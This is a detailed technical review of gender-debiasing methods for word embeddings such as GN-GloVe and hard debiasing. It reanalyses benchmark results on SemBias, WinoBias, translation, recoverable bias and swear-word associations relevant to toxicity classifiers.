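Each SemBias item contains four word pairs. One differs in gender by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress"; one reflects a gender stereotype, such as "doctor" and "nurse"; and two are unrelated to gender, such as "dog" and "cat" or "cup" and "lid". A program subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair and picks the pair whose difference has the highest cosine similarity with "he" minus "she". The right choice is the definitional pair, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Zhao and colleagues combined each of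 22 definitional pairs with each of 20 stereotyped ones to get 440 items.

The program chose the definitional pair in 97.7% of the items with GN-GloVe, compared with 80.2% with GloVe and 84.1% with Hard-GloVe. It chose the stereotyped pair in 1.4% of the items with GN-GloVe, compared with 10.9% with GloVe and 6.4% with Hard-GloVe.

These figures flatter GN-GloVe, because 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were also seed words in its training. Since training pushes the gender coordinates of seed words apart, the differences within all these pairs share one large entry with "he" minus "she", which raises the cosine similarity more or less automatically. The other two pairs were not seeds, and they account for 40 of the items. Converting the published percentages into counts separates the two groups:

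| Vectors | Correct on the 400 items with seed pairs | Correct on the 40 items with other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 330 (82.5%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Hard-GloVe | 360 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| GN-GloVe | 400 (100%) | 30 (75%) |

GN-GloVe made all ten of its errors on the 40 items that were not seed pairs. Those items are the fairer test because they show whether the vectors represent gender correctly in words that the training did not explicitly push apart. They are also harder in general, since plain GloVe scored lower on them than on the seed pairs too.

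GN-GloVe still scores higher than GloVe on the fairer test, at 75% against 57.5%, but the difference is only seven items. The 40 items also reuse just two definitional pairs, each with 20 different stereotyped pairs, so they provide much less information than 40 independent items would. Shin and colleagues repeated the test and got the same score for GN-GloVe. They found it significantly better than hard debiasing but not significantly different from plain GloVe. Hard debiasing scored 50% in their version and 25% in the original, a sign that the figures are unstable. With only two definitional pairs, one wrongly neutralized word can affect half of the items.

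In Shin and colleagues' comparison, the best result of this kind, apart from those of their own methods, came from adding Kaneko and Bollegala's gender-preserving method to GN-GloVe. This raised the score to 82.5%, or 33 of the 40 items, which differed significantly from plain GloVe's score.

### The general quality of the vectors

Word similarity tests compare the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings, to check whether debiasing has damaged the rest of a word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues used six of these tests, and GN-GloVe's correlation with the ratings was higher than GloVe's on five. The largest gain was on a set of rare words, from 37.3 to 40.0 (rank correlation times 100). On the sixth test, a set of only 65 pairs, the default version of GN-GloVe scored 1.2 points lower than GloVe, and the L2 version scored 1.1 points higher.

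Analogy scores fell by about two points, from 70.8% to 68.9% on one standard set and from 45.8% to 43.7% on another. The loss seems real, since two other groups also found it in the released vectors. On the second set, Kumar and colleagues measured a drop from 51.5% to 49.3%, and Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, measured a drop from 54.2% to 51.9%. Wang and colleagues got the same scores with and without the gender coordinate.

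The gender terms may not have caused either the gains or the losses. The limit on the size of the numbers in the vectors may also have had an effect, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it separately. Hard debiasing, which changes only the gender component, did not change the analogy scores and barely changed the similarity scores.

Shin and colleagues also tested the vectors on three word-labelling tasks: identifying parts of speech, grouping words into phrases and recognizing names. GN-GloVe lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) by about 0.6% on parts of speech and by less than 0.01% on the other two. Hard debiasing had almost exactly the same effect. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021), which uses GN-GloVe as a baseline, reports better results for its own methods on the same three tasks. These tasks show that the vectors remain usable but do not measure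 whether a system treats men and women differently.

### Whom a pronoun refers to

Zhao and colleagues tested GN-GloVe for bias in only one task, coreference resolution, which involves working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. They used WinoBias, a set of test sentences about people identified only by their occupation, from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

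One of the sentences is "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." "He" refers to the CEO, since the person who gives the raise is the generous one, and this fits the stereotype. The paired sentence replaces "he" with "she", which still refers to the CEO but goes against the stereotype. A system that relied only on the meaning of the sentence would do equally well on both. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested three coreference systems of different designs and found that the F1 score was on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical sentences.

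Zhao and colleagues trained the same neural coreference system with each set of vectors on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text. They tested it on WinoBias Type 1 sentences, where grammar alone doesn't show whom the pronoun refers to. With plain GloVe, the system scored 76.2 on stereotypical sentences and 46.0 on anti-stereotypical ones, a gap of 30.2 points. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5, and deleting the gender coordinate reduced it to 16.1. Hard-GloVe had the smallest gap, at 15.7.

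Part of the improvement came from worse results on stereotypical sentences. With the full GN-GloVe vectors, the score on these fell by 3.8 points, while the score on the others rose by 5.9. A drop would be expected if the system had been relying on stereotypes to get some of these sentences right. Performance on ordinary OntoNotes text hardly changed, at 66.5 with GloVe, 66.2 with GN-GloVe and 65.9 without the gender coordinate.

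Deleting the coordinate probably helps because it contains both the gender of "he" and the gender stereotype attached to "CEO". During training, the system can learn that two expressions with similar values there often refer to the same person, which is useful for "he" and "waiter" but misleading for "he" and "CEO". The remaining gap of 16.1 points is more than half of the original, so the neutral parts of the vectors or the coreference system's training text must account for much of the bias.

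Hard debiasing did equally well, which weakens the case for GN-GloVe, since GN-GloVe requires retraining. However, WinoBias doesn't measure how well embeddings preserve gender information, because neither occupation in a sentence has a definite gender.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the released GN-GloVe vectors and the same kind of coreference system. They added sentences of Type 2, in which grammar does help. The gaps in F1 points were:

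| Vectors | Type 1, Zhao and colleagues | Type 1, Wang and colleagues | Type 2, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 16.1 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Hard-GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 | 2.3 |

In the repeat study, GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing on Type 1 and worse on Type 2. The gap for GN-GloVe differs by 8.5 points between the two studies, more than most of the differences between debiasing methods. Neither paper reports how much the gap varies across training runs of the same system, so ranking the methods on these numbers would be unwise. In both studies, GN-GloVe cuts the gap by a third or more, and deleting the gender coordinate cuts it a little further.

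Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger form of hard debiasing that removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". This reduced the Type 1 gap from 19.7 to 10.4, nearly the same as for GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate. The result supports the idea that a system needs gender information in both the pronoun and the occupation to link them by stereotype.

### A newer coreference system

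*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) used a later coreference system that combines static vectors with ELMo, a model that computes a new vector for each word in its sentence. Dawkins debiased only the static vectors, so the system could still have picked up stereotypes from ELMo. The neutral part of GN-GloVe nevertheless reduced the WinoBias gap from 29.0 points to 2.3, and Hard-GloVe reduced it to 7.4. Accuracy on ordinary text was nearly the same as with plain GloVe.

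Dawkins then wrote sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Here "they" refers to the nurse, and the sentence combines a stereotypically female job with an adjective that people more often apply to women. In the opposite version, the nurse likes the doctor, and "they" refers to the doctor. There were 4,096 sentences of each kind. With plain GloVe, the system was right in 64.2% of the stereotypical sentences and 46.8% of the others, a gap of 17.4 points. With the neutral part of GN-GloVe, the gap was 18.3 points, so the debiasing did not reduce it.

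The word vectors may explain this. In plain GloVe, the stereotypically female adjectives were closer to words such as "she" and "woman" than to their male counterparts, by 0.069 in average cosine similarity. This difference almost disappeared in the neutral part of GN-GloVe. But the adjectives were still closer to stereotypically female occupations than to stereotypically male ones, by 0.066, compared with 0.064 in GloVe. GN-GloVe had removed the adjectives' association with explicitly gendered words but kept associations such as the one between "beautiful" and "nurse", which are enough for the system to use in these sentences.

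Changing the coreference system's training text also had a large effect. Dawkins used gender swapping, which adds sentences with pairs such as "he" and "she" exchanged. With plain GloVe, this reduced the WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 8.0 and the gap on the new sentences from 17.4 to 6.4. With the neutral part of GN-GloVe, it reduced the gap on the new sentences to 2.4 but reversed the WinoBias gap, so that the system did 7.0 points better on anti-stereotypical sentences. With Hard-GloVe, it widened the gap on the new sentences to 27.0.

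Results also do not carry over reliably from one system to another. Kumar and colleagues' own debiasing method left a WinoBias gap of 0.4 points in the older coreference system but 19.6 points in the newer one.

### Translation into Spanish

In translation, a system may need to use gender to be fair. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, tested how systems translate the English word "friend" into Spanish, where it is *amiga* for a woman and *amigo* for a man. Their test sentences begin "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as" and end with an occupation. Other versions replace "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John". A system that chooses the gender from the occupation will use *amigo* for a woman who works as a mechanic.

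They trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the 16.6 million sentence pairs they used for the translation system, and translated the seed lists for the Spanish side. This is a rare test of GN-GloVe in a language with grammatical gender. They put the vectors into the encoder (which reads the English), the decoder (which writes the Spanish), or both, and let training adjust them further. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures overlap with a human translation. The last two columns give the percentage of sentences in which "friend" was correctly translated as *amiga*.

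| Starting vectors | Where | BLEU | "her" | "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| GloVe | encoder | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| GloVe | decoder | 30.24 | 95.0 | 4.0 |
| GloVe | both | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | encoder | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | decoder | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | both | 29.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | encoder | 29.12 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
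| GN-GloVe | decoder | 30.13 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
| GN-GloVe | both | 30.74 | 99.6 | 56.4 |

Using GN-GloVe in both parts of the translation system gave the best translations overall, though the differences in BLEU are small. This system also handled "her" well, but so did the one without pretrained vectors. With "Mary", all three GN-GloVe systems did worse than that baseline. Every system almost always got "him" and "John" right, so nearly all the errors were in sentences about women.

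One possible reason is that GN-GloVe treats first names as neutral if the seed lists omit them, so training penalizes the female leaning of "Mary". But plain GloVe ranged from 0% to 90% on the same sentences depending on which parts of the system used the vectors, so chance differences between training runs may matter as much as debiasing. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà also point to better translations of some occupations. For a female refrigeration mechanic, only the system with GN-GloVe in both parts produced the feminine *mecánica*.

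### Language modelling and sentence classification

There seems to be no published test of how GN-GloVe affects gender bias in a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. The closest is *Impact of Gender Debiased Word Embeddings in Language Modeling* (Basta and Costa-jussà, 2021), which tested word2vec vectors with hard debiasing rather than GN-GloVe. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a sentence a lower probability. Sentences such as "she is a mother" had a perplexity 52% higher than sentences such as "he is a father" with the ordinary vectors, and 50% higher with the debiased ones. When the model learned its own vectors from scratch, the difference was only 17%. Changing "he" to "she" in sentences about stereotypically male jobs raised perplexity by 28% before debiasing and 27% after. Basta and Costa-jussà count these changes as a reduction in bias,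 but they are very small.

The closest thing to a test of GN-GloVe in a text classifier is in natural language inference, where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dawkins (2021), in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference*, paired sentences about "a person" with the same sentences about a man or a woman. Neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal" follows from "A person prepared a meal". But a classifier with ordinary GloVe vectors treated "person" as male by default, giving a 93% probability that the "he" sentence follows and 24% that the "she" sentence does.

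Dawkins repeated the test with eight debiasing methods, including hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, on 15,744 sentence pairs. Some methods removed the difference between "he" and "she" by making their vectors nearly identical, but none removed much of the difference between nouns such as "man" and "woman". Even when the answers for the two genders became more alike, they were often no closer to the correct answer, since a classifier can be equally wrong about both.

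This appears to be the only published sentence classifier trained on GN-GloVe, and no one seems to have used the vectors to classify hate speech or toxicity.

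## Gender information that remains after debiasing

GN-GloVe weakened the link between stereotypically female adjectives and words such as "she", but Dawkins found that it left those adjectives as close to stereotypically female jobs as before. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already found the same pattern across thousands of words. After debiasing, words that share a stereotype are still close together, and a simple program can identify which gender each word was previously associated with.

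"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) compared two sets of released vectors, GN-GloVe and hard-debiased word2vec, each with its ordinary counterpart. The counterpart of GN-GloVe is plain GloVe trained on the same Wikipedia text.

### Five tests

Four of the five tests depend on a word's original bias, which is the dot product of its ordinary vector with the difference between "he" and "she". Debiasing should bring the dot product close to zero for neutral words, and the tests measure how much of the original value can still be recovered from the debiased vectors. Gonen and Goldberg started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in each set and removed those with capitals, digits or punctuation, very long entries, and the gendered words on each method's own lists. That left 47,698 words for GN-GloVe and 26,189 for word2vec.

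The filter removed only about 2,300 GN-GloVe entries, so nearly all the frequent ones must be in lower case. Wang and colleagues also treat the Wikipedia vectors as lower-case. This casts some doubt on the note about capital letters in the repository of Zhao and colleagues, and anyone who downloads the file should check which spellings it contains.

The first test combines the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, then splits them into two groups using k-means, which groups vectors by distance alone. The groups matched the original bias for all of the words with plain GloVe and for 85.6% with GN-GloVe. Random grouping would match about 50%.

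Gonen and Goldberg also trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others. The classifier could draw curved boundaries. It was right for 98.65% of the words with plain GloVe (54 errors) and 96.53% with GN-GloVe (139 errors).

Two more tests look at a word's nearest neighbours. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "woman", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had a female bias of their own. Gonen and Goldberg therefore counted how many of a word's neighbours were originally male-biased and correlated the count with the word's own original bias, first for the vocabulary in general and then for a list of professions. The table gives all four results:

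| Test | GloVe | GN-GloVe | word2vec | Hard-debiased word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 100% | 85.6% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier predicts original bias | 98.65% | 96.53% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same, for professions only | 0.820 | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

GN-GloVe does better than hard debiasing on the clustering test and worse on the other three. The two methods started from different vectors and different text, so comparing each method with its own starting point is more reliable. By that comparison, GN-GloVe changed very little except on the clustering test.

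The fifth test is WEAT, with first names in place of words like "girl" and "brother", which both debiasing methods handle directly. The names were still associated with stereotypes in all three versions of the test, which compared career with family words, mathematics with arts words, and science with arts words. The p-values were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe, and 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for hard debiasing. The first GN-GloVe figure corresponds to one of the 12,870 ways to split sixteen words into two sets of eight.

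A low p-value shows that an association exists but not how large it is. Wang and colleagues report effect sizes for the same kind of test with names:

| Vectors | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Hard-GloVe | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

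By this measure, GN-GloVe did not reduce the career stereotype and strengthened the mathematics one. The mathematics result did not hold when Shin and colleagues used gendered words instead of names. In their test, the effect went from 0.49 in plain GloVe to −0.17 in GN-GloVe, a slight bias in the opposite direction. They also found no improvement for career and family, where the effect was 1.61 in GloVe and 1.64 in GN-GloVe.

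### Was the gender coordinate included?

Gonen and Goldberg do not state whether they removed GN-GloVe's gender coordinate before testing. If they kept it, finding gender information would be unsurprising, because the coordinate stores stereotypes as well as definitions. In lecture slides called *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Gonen (2022) describes removing the last coordinate as the way to ignore the gender information. This makes it plausible that the tests used the neutral part, but does not confirm it.

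Wang and colleagues ran the clustering test with and without the gender coordinate. With 500 words per gender, the clusters matched the original bias for 100% of the words with the coordinate and 99.7% without it. With 1,000 words per gender, the figures were 99.9% and 88.5%. The neutral part of the vectors therefore also contains gender information, whichever version Gonen and Goldberg used.

Neither of the figures for 500 words is close to Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6%. The two groups differ even more on hard-debiased word2vec, for which Gonen and Goldberg report 92.5% and Wang and colleagues 74.3%. Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1 before clustering, and k-means can settle on different groupings from different starting points. So the exact percentage depends a good deal on the set-up, and a difference of ten points between two papers is weak evidence of which method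 is better.

### Why the information survives

Take two vectors $u$ and $v$ and a gender direction $g$ of length 1. Their dot product is the sum of a gender part and a remainder,

$$u\cdot v=(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+u_\perp\cdot v_\perp ,$$

where $u_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ are the vectors with the part along $g$ removed. Suppose two words each have a female leaning of 0.2 and their dot product is 0.6. Gender contributes only 0.04 of that, and removing it leaves 0.56. The two words remain neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg make the same point in words when they observe that most pairs keep their previous similarity almost by definition. Pairs such as "receptionist" and "softball", where gender accounted for most of the similarity, are exceptions.

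GN-GloVe's penalty also acts along a single direction. "Nurse" and "midwife" both occur near "patient", "ward" and "birth", so the GloVe term in the loss gives them similar vectors regardless of the penalty's effect along that direction.

A made-up example with three coordinates shows how the groups survive. The coordinates stand for gender (male positive), care and engineering:

| Word | Full vector | Without the gender coordinate |
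|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| engineer | (0.5, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.7) |

After the gender coordinate is deleted, the cosine similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.99, as is that of "engineer" and "mechanic". Similarities between words from different groups range from 0 to 0.28, so k-means would easily recover the original groups. A classifier could use an even simpler rule and label a word as formerly female-leaning if its care coordinate is larger than its engineering coordinate.

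Also removing the direction that runs from engineering to care would block that rule, but it would move all four words to (0.4, 0.4). The vectors would then carry no gender information, but they would also no longer distinguish a nurse from an engineer. Removing such a direction from real vectors would lose less topic information, because they have hundreds of coordinates and gender overlaps only partially with topic.

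Hargrave provides good evidence that the groups do not depend on explicitly gendered words. Before training GloVe on samples of Wikipedia, he replaced both words of each gendered pair, such as "he" and "she", with a single token, and replaced 7,082 first names with one shared token. After training, he gave both words of each pair the same vector, apart from an added gender coordinate. All other words had a zero in that coordinate, so their gender component was exactly zero. Yet when he repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests, his method generally reduced the remaining bias by less than earlier methods had. Words like "nurse" and "receptionist" presumably still shared many contexts after the gendered pronouns and names were replaced.

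### Methods that try to remove more

Several later methods are designed to remove more of the gender information, and they differ mainly in how much they can move neutral words relative to one another.

The gender-preserving method of Kaneko and Bollegala allows the least. It starts from finished vectors and uses an autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which an encoder transforms each vector and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the result. The encoder's output becomes the debiased vector. Kaneko and Bollegala divide words into feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped ones, so that "bikini" can stay feminine while "nurse" loses its leaning. With the weights they chose, the training loss is

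$$L=0.0001\,(L_f+L_m+L_g)+L_r .$$

$L_f$ and $L_m$ keep feminine and masculine words recognizable, $L_g$ penalizes neutral and stereotyped words for any component along the gender direction, and $L_r$ is the error in rebuilding the original vectors.

The last term works against thorough debiasing. If the decoder can rebuild the original vector from the debiased one, the same calculation also recovers the original gender leaning. In Wang and colleagues' clustering test, with 500 words per gender, applying the method to either plain GloVe or GN-GloVe left the score at 100%. The method's better SemBias score, described earlier, reflects how well it separates definitions from stereotypes along the he–she direction, not how much gender information it removes.

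RAN-Debias, by Kumar and colleagues, targets the neighbours directly. For each neutral word it looks at the 100 nearest words and picks out those whose similarity to it comes from gender by more than 5%. It then searches for a new vector $w_d$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac18F_r+\tfrac68F_a+\tfrac18F_n ,$$

where $F_r$ (repulsion) is the average similarity of the new vector to those neighbours, $F_a$ (attraction) grows as it moves away from the word's old vector, and $F_n$ (neutralization) is the size of its gender component. For "nurse", this moved "housekeeper" from 29th to 152nd place among the nearest words and kept "midwife" in second.

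Kumar and colleagues devised their own score instead of running the clustering test. It is roughly the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours for which gender accounts for more than 5% of the original similarity, averaged with more weight on words that appear in many such neighbourhoods. RAN-Debias scored 0.006, Hard-GloVe 0.015 and plain GloVe, which has no debiasing, 0.038. GN-GloVe did worse than all three, at 0.052. This may be because of its gender coordinate, which would make words with the same stereotype more similar if Kumar and colleagues left it in.

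RAN-Debias has an advantage on this score because its repulsion term uses the same definition of a suspect neighbour. The term still has a real effect, since the score without it was 0.015, the same as for Hard-GloVe. But the term uses the neighbours' old vectors, so two suspect neighbours that both move could end up near each other again. A clustering test on the finished vectors would show how often this happens.

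Shin and colleagues rebuild the vectors more thoroughly, using an encoder that splits each GloVe vector into 295 numbers for general meaning and 5 for gender. Training makes the first part the same for "he" and "she" and other such pairs, and trains a small classifier to predict gender from the second part. Another network learns to predict the gender numbers from the other 295, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction worse.

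For a word such as "nurse", the method then produces a counterpart with the opposite gender. If the classifier gives the original a maleness score of 0.2, the counterpart should score 0.8. The decoder turns both into word vectors, and the midpoint between them becomes the debiased vector. Additional loss terms keep the difference between the two vectors close to the differences within gendered pairs, so that the change affects gender and little else. One version assumes these differences lie along a straight line, while the kernel version allows for curves.

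Among the methods Shin and colleagues compared, including GN-GloVe, the kernel version had the lowest clustering accuracy and the weakest correlation with neighbours' bias. In their WEAT for career and family, the straight-line version cut the effect size from 1.61 to −0.09 and the kernel version cut it to 0.67. Shin and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge analogies produced with the different vectors. The average score for freedom from gender bias rose from 0.45 with plain GloVe to 0.64 with the straight-line version, but the score for making sense fell from 0.88 to 0.68. The combination of GN-GloVe with Kaneko and Bollegala's method scored lowest on both, at 0.33 and 0.42.

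### Word frequency and Double-Hard Debias

Wang and colleagues suspected that hard debiasing fails partly because it gets the gender direction wrong. A word's frequency affects its vector, and so affects the differences between vectors that define the direction. To check this, they trained GloVe twice, adding extra copies of sentences that contain "boy" the second time. The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, while that between "man" and "woman" changed by only 1.8%.

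The Double-Hard Debias method therefore removes another direction before it removes gender. It first finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, since earlier work had linked these to word frequency. For each one separately, it deletes the direction, applies hard debiasing, clusters the 500 most biased words of each gender, and measures how well the clusters match the gender split. It then drops the direction whose deletion gives the worst match. This was the second direction for the Wikipedia GloVe vectors and the eighth for word2vec.

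Clustering accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Words per gender | GloVe | GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | Gender-preserving method on GN-GloVe | Hard-GloVe | Double-Hard GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59.0 | 51.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 62.1 | 55.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 68.1 | 59.5 |

A score of 55.5% is close to chance, but an improvement was expected because Double-Hard Debias chooses its extra direction by minimizing this score on the same kind of word list. The WEAT results are a more independent check, and they hardly differ between Double-Hard Debias and ordinary hard debiasing. The effect size for the association of names with career and family words was 1.53 for Double-Hard Debias, which was still highly significant, compared with 1.55 for Hard-GloVe and 1.81 for plain GloVe.

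Vectors can pass the clustering test and still keep a strong gender stereotype. K-means finds only the most prominent division among the words, so the score drops if gender is no longer that division, even though a trained classifier might still detect gender fairly easily. Wang and colleagues did not include the classifier test, which would have been harder to pass.

### Adversarial debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg expected adversarial debiasing to leave as much gender information in word vectors as the two methods they tested, but they did not test it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*. In this method, a program called the adversary predicts a word's gender component from its vector. The adversary is trained to improve its predictions, while the vectors are trained at the same time to represent the text and make those predictions less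 accurate.

On Kenna's vectors, adversarial debiasing reduced clustering accuracy from 99.4% to 66%, compared with 88.9% after hard debiasing. It reduced the correlation with neighbours' bias from 0.884 to 0.431, compared with 0.693. These are large improvements, but the vectors came from a single short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. The clustering test used the 200 most biased words in each direction, together almost a third of that vocabulary, so many of them can't have been very biased. The adversarial vectors also had twice as much training as the hard-debiased ones, and Kenna did not test whether they still represented the meanings of words. I would treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment on a normal amount of text, as Kenna also recommends.

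Kaneko and Bollegala cite a 2018 study in which Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders against an adversary. The adversary ended up doing no better than chance, yet a new classifier trained on the finished output could still recover the hidden attribute quite accurately. An adversary's failure therefore shows only that that adversary could not find the information at that point in training.

In the slides, Gonen recommends two other approaches: swapping names and gendered words in the training text, and iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender from the word vectors and then removes the direction the classifier used.

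### Does recoverable gender matter?

Gonen and Goldberg think the gender information that remains after debiasing matters more than the associations debiasing removes. They call stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and expect discrimination to come from links among words that are not openly gendered. In their example, a program that screens job applications for a firm that has mostly hired men may learn from the firm's records to count certain words against an applicant, and women may use those words more often. The program would also penalize words that never appeared in the records if their vectors are similar, because it treats words with similar vectors alike. Deleting names and pronouns from the applications would not prevent this.

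The main objection is that the tests may measure topic as much as gender. Gonen and Goldberg list some of the words they clustered in the word2vec vectors. The most female-biased included "petite", "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie", "burly" and "training_camp". The female-biased "sew" and "diets" and the male-biased "teammates" and "knee_surgery" were near the cut-off. A program that could only tell sports reporting from articles about clothes and family would do well on such a list. "Mums" is female by definition and arguably should have been excluded. These words come from news text, and the GN-GloVe list, which comes from Wikipedia, may have a different mix of topics.

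Two more experiments would help show how much of the information that remains after debiasing is about topic. The first is to repeat the classifier test within a single topic, such as sports. If the original bias were still predictable there, topic could not be the whole explanation. The profession test partly does this, since all its words are jobs, but jobs differ in topic too. The second is to choose a direction unrelated to gender, take the 500 most extreme words at either end, remove the direction and cluster the words. If 85 or 90% of the words still fell into their old groups, the clustering result would be a general property of word vectors and only weak evidence about gender in particular. Gonen and Goldberg have no such baseline because they compare the vectors only before and after debiasing.

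Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that hard debiasing works in a defined sense and that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The WEAT results above therefore deserve less weight than their small p-values suggest. But the proof about hard debiasing covers a word's relation to the gendered pairs used to define the gender direction, not the relation between words such as "nurse" and "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg themselves call hard debiasing a perfect solution to the narrower problem of removing the gender direction.

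Even if the groups reflected only topic, they could still do harm. A screening program that marks down applicants for experience in care work disadvantages women even if nothing in it represents gender, but a program that matches applicants to nursing jobs needs the same information. The two programs use the same vectors and differ in their labels and use, so I don't think a clustering score can decide between the two sides. The score shows that a classifier could use the cue, but we have to examine the classifier's decisions to find out whether it does and whom that disadvantages.

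Some researchers would object to that conclusion. Kenna cites Blodgett and colleagues, who argue in their 2020 survey of 146 papers that a demeaning representation is a harm in itself, apart from its effect on any later task. On that view, a stereotyped vector is already a problem. The view is harder to apply to the groups of words in these tests, because "nurse" may be near "receptionist" due to a stereotype, the contexts the two words share, or both.

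### What a male–female axis leaves out

All the tests above give each word one of two labels, male or female, according to the side of zero on which it originally fell. First names show the limits of this. Hargrave uses United States records in which 1,729 girls and 456 boys received the name Taylor in 2020. He gives every name a value between −1, for names given only to girls, and 1, for names given only to boys:

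$$\frac{\text{boys}-\text{girls}}{\text{boys}+\text{girls}} .$$

The name Taylor scores −0.58 on the 2020 figures alone. GN-GloVe has no such scale and treats names outside its seed lists as neutral. Kumar and colleagues instead exempt names from debiasing, because conveying gender is part of what names do.

Like GN-GloVe, the later methods do not account for non-binary people. Shin and colleagues acknowledge broader definitions of gender but limit their work to male and female, and suggest that their network could accommodate more categories. Finding seed data for this would be difficult because their method, like GN-GloVe, learns gender from word pairs such as "he" and "she", and there is no obvious third word to add to each pair. A set of vectors could also associate "nonbinary" or "transgender" with insults and still get a perfect score on every test in this section.

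Gender debiasing also leaves out race, which is not independent of gender. Kumar and colleagues found that "filipina" ranked 31st among the words closest to "nurse" in plain GloVe. That link combines gender with national origin, and a penalty on the he–she direction addresses only gender. Shin and colleagues mention earlier work that found a similar association between "housekeeper" and "Hispanic".

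The WEAT experiments have the same limitation because of the names they use. Gonen and Goldberg tested names such as Amy, Lisa, John and Greg. They included none of the names, such as Lakisha and Darnell, that Caliskan and colleagues had used to show that word vectors associate African Americans with unpleasant words. A method could remove the career stereotype for Amy and leave it in place for Lakisha, and readers could not detect the difference from the published scores.

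## How a toxicity classifier becomes biased and how that is measured

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, which a website uses to decide whether to hide the comment, send it to a moderator or let it through. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They call a classifier biased if it performs better on comments with some identity terms (words that name a social group) than on comments with others. Early classifiers trained on their data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This bias can come from the word vectors, the training comments, the labels or the design of the classifier.

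### Offensive associations in the vectors

Tests such as WEAT check whether "woman" is close to words about family or the arts. For a filter of abusive comments, it may matter more whether "woman" is close to swear words. Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues measured this for 15 sets of static vectors in *SOS* (2022). They averaged the vectors of 279 swear words and took the cosine similarity of each identity term with that average. They then rescaled the results within each set so that the identity term closest to the swear words scores 1 and the furthest scores 0.

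Words for women scored higher than words for men in 13 of the 15 sets. These are some of the mean scores:

| Vectors | Women | Men | Non-white ethnicities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.679 | 0.447 | 0.464 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.234 |
| The same, debiased for gender | 0.266 | 0.220 | 0.354 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.456 |
| The same, hard-debiased | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.471 |

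The debiased GloVe vectors were made with the method from *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, not GN-GloVe. Debiasing for gender roughly halved the difference between the scores for women and men in GloVe and removed it in word2vec. The score for non-white ethnicities rose in both, and Elsafoury and colleagues warn that reducing one bias may increase another. But the rescaling could explain part of that rise. If debiasing changes which identity term is closest to or furthest from the swear words, every other term's score changes too, even if its vector stays the same.

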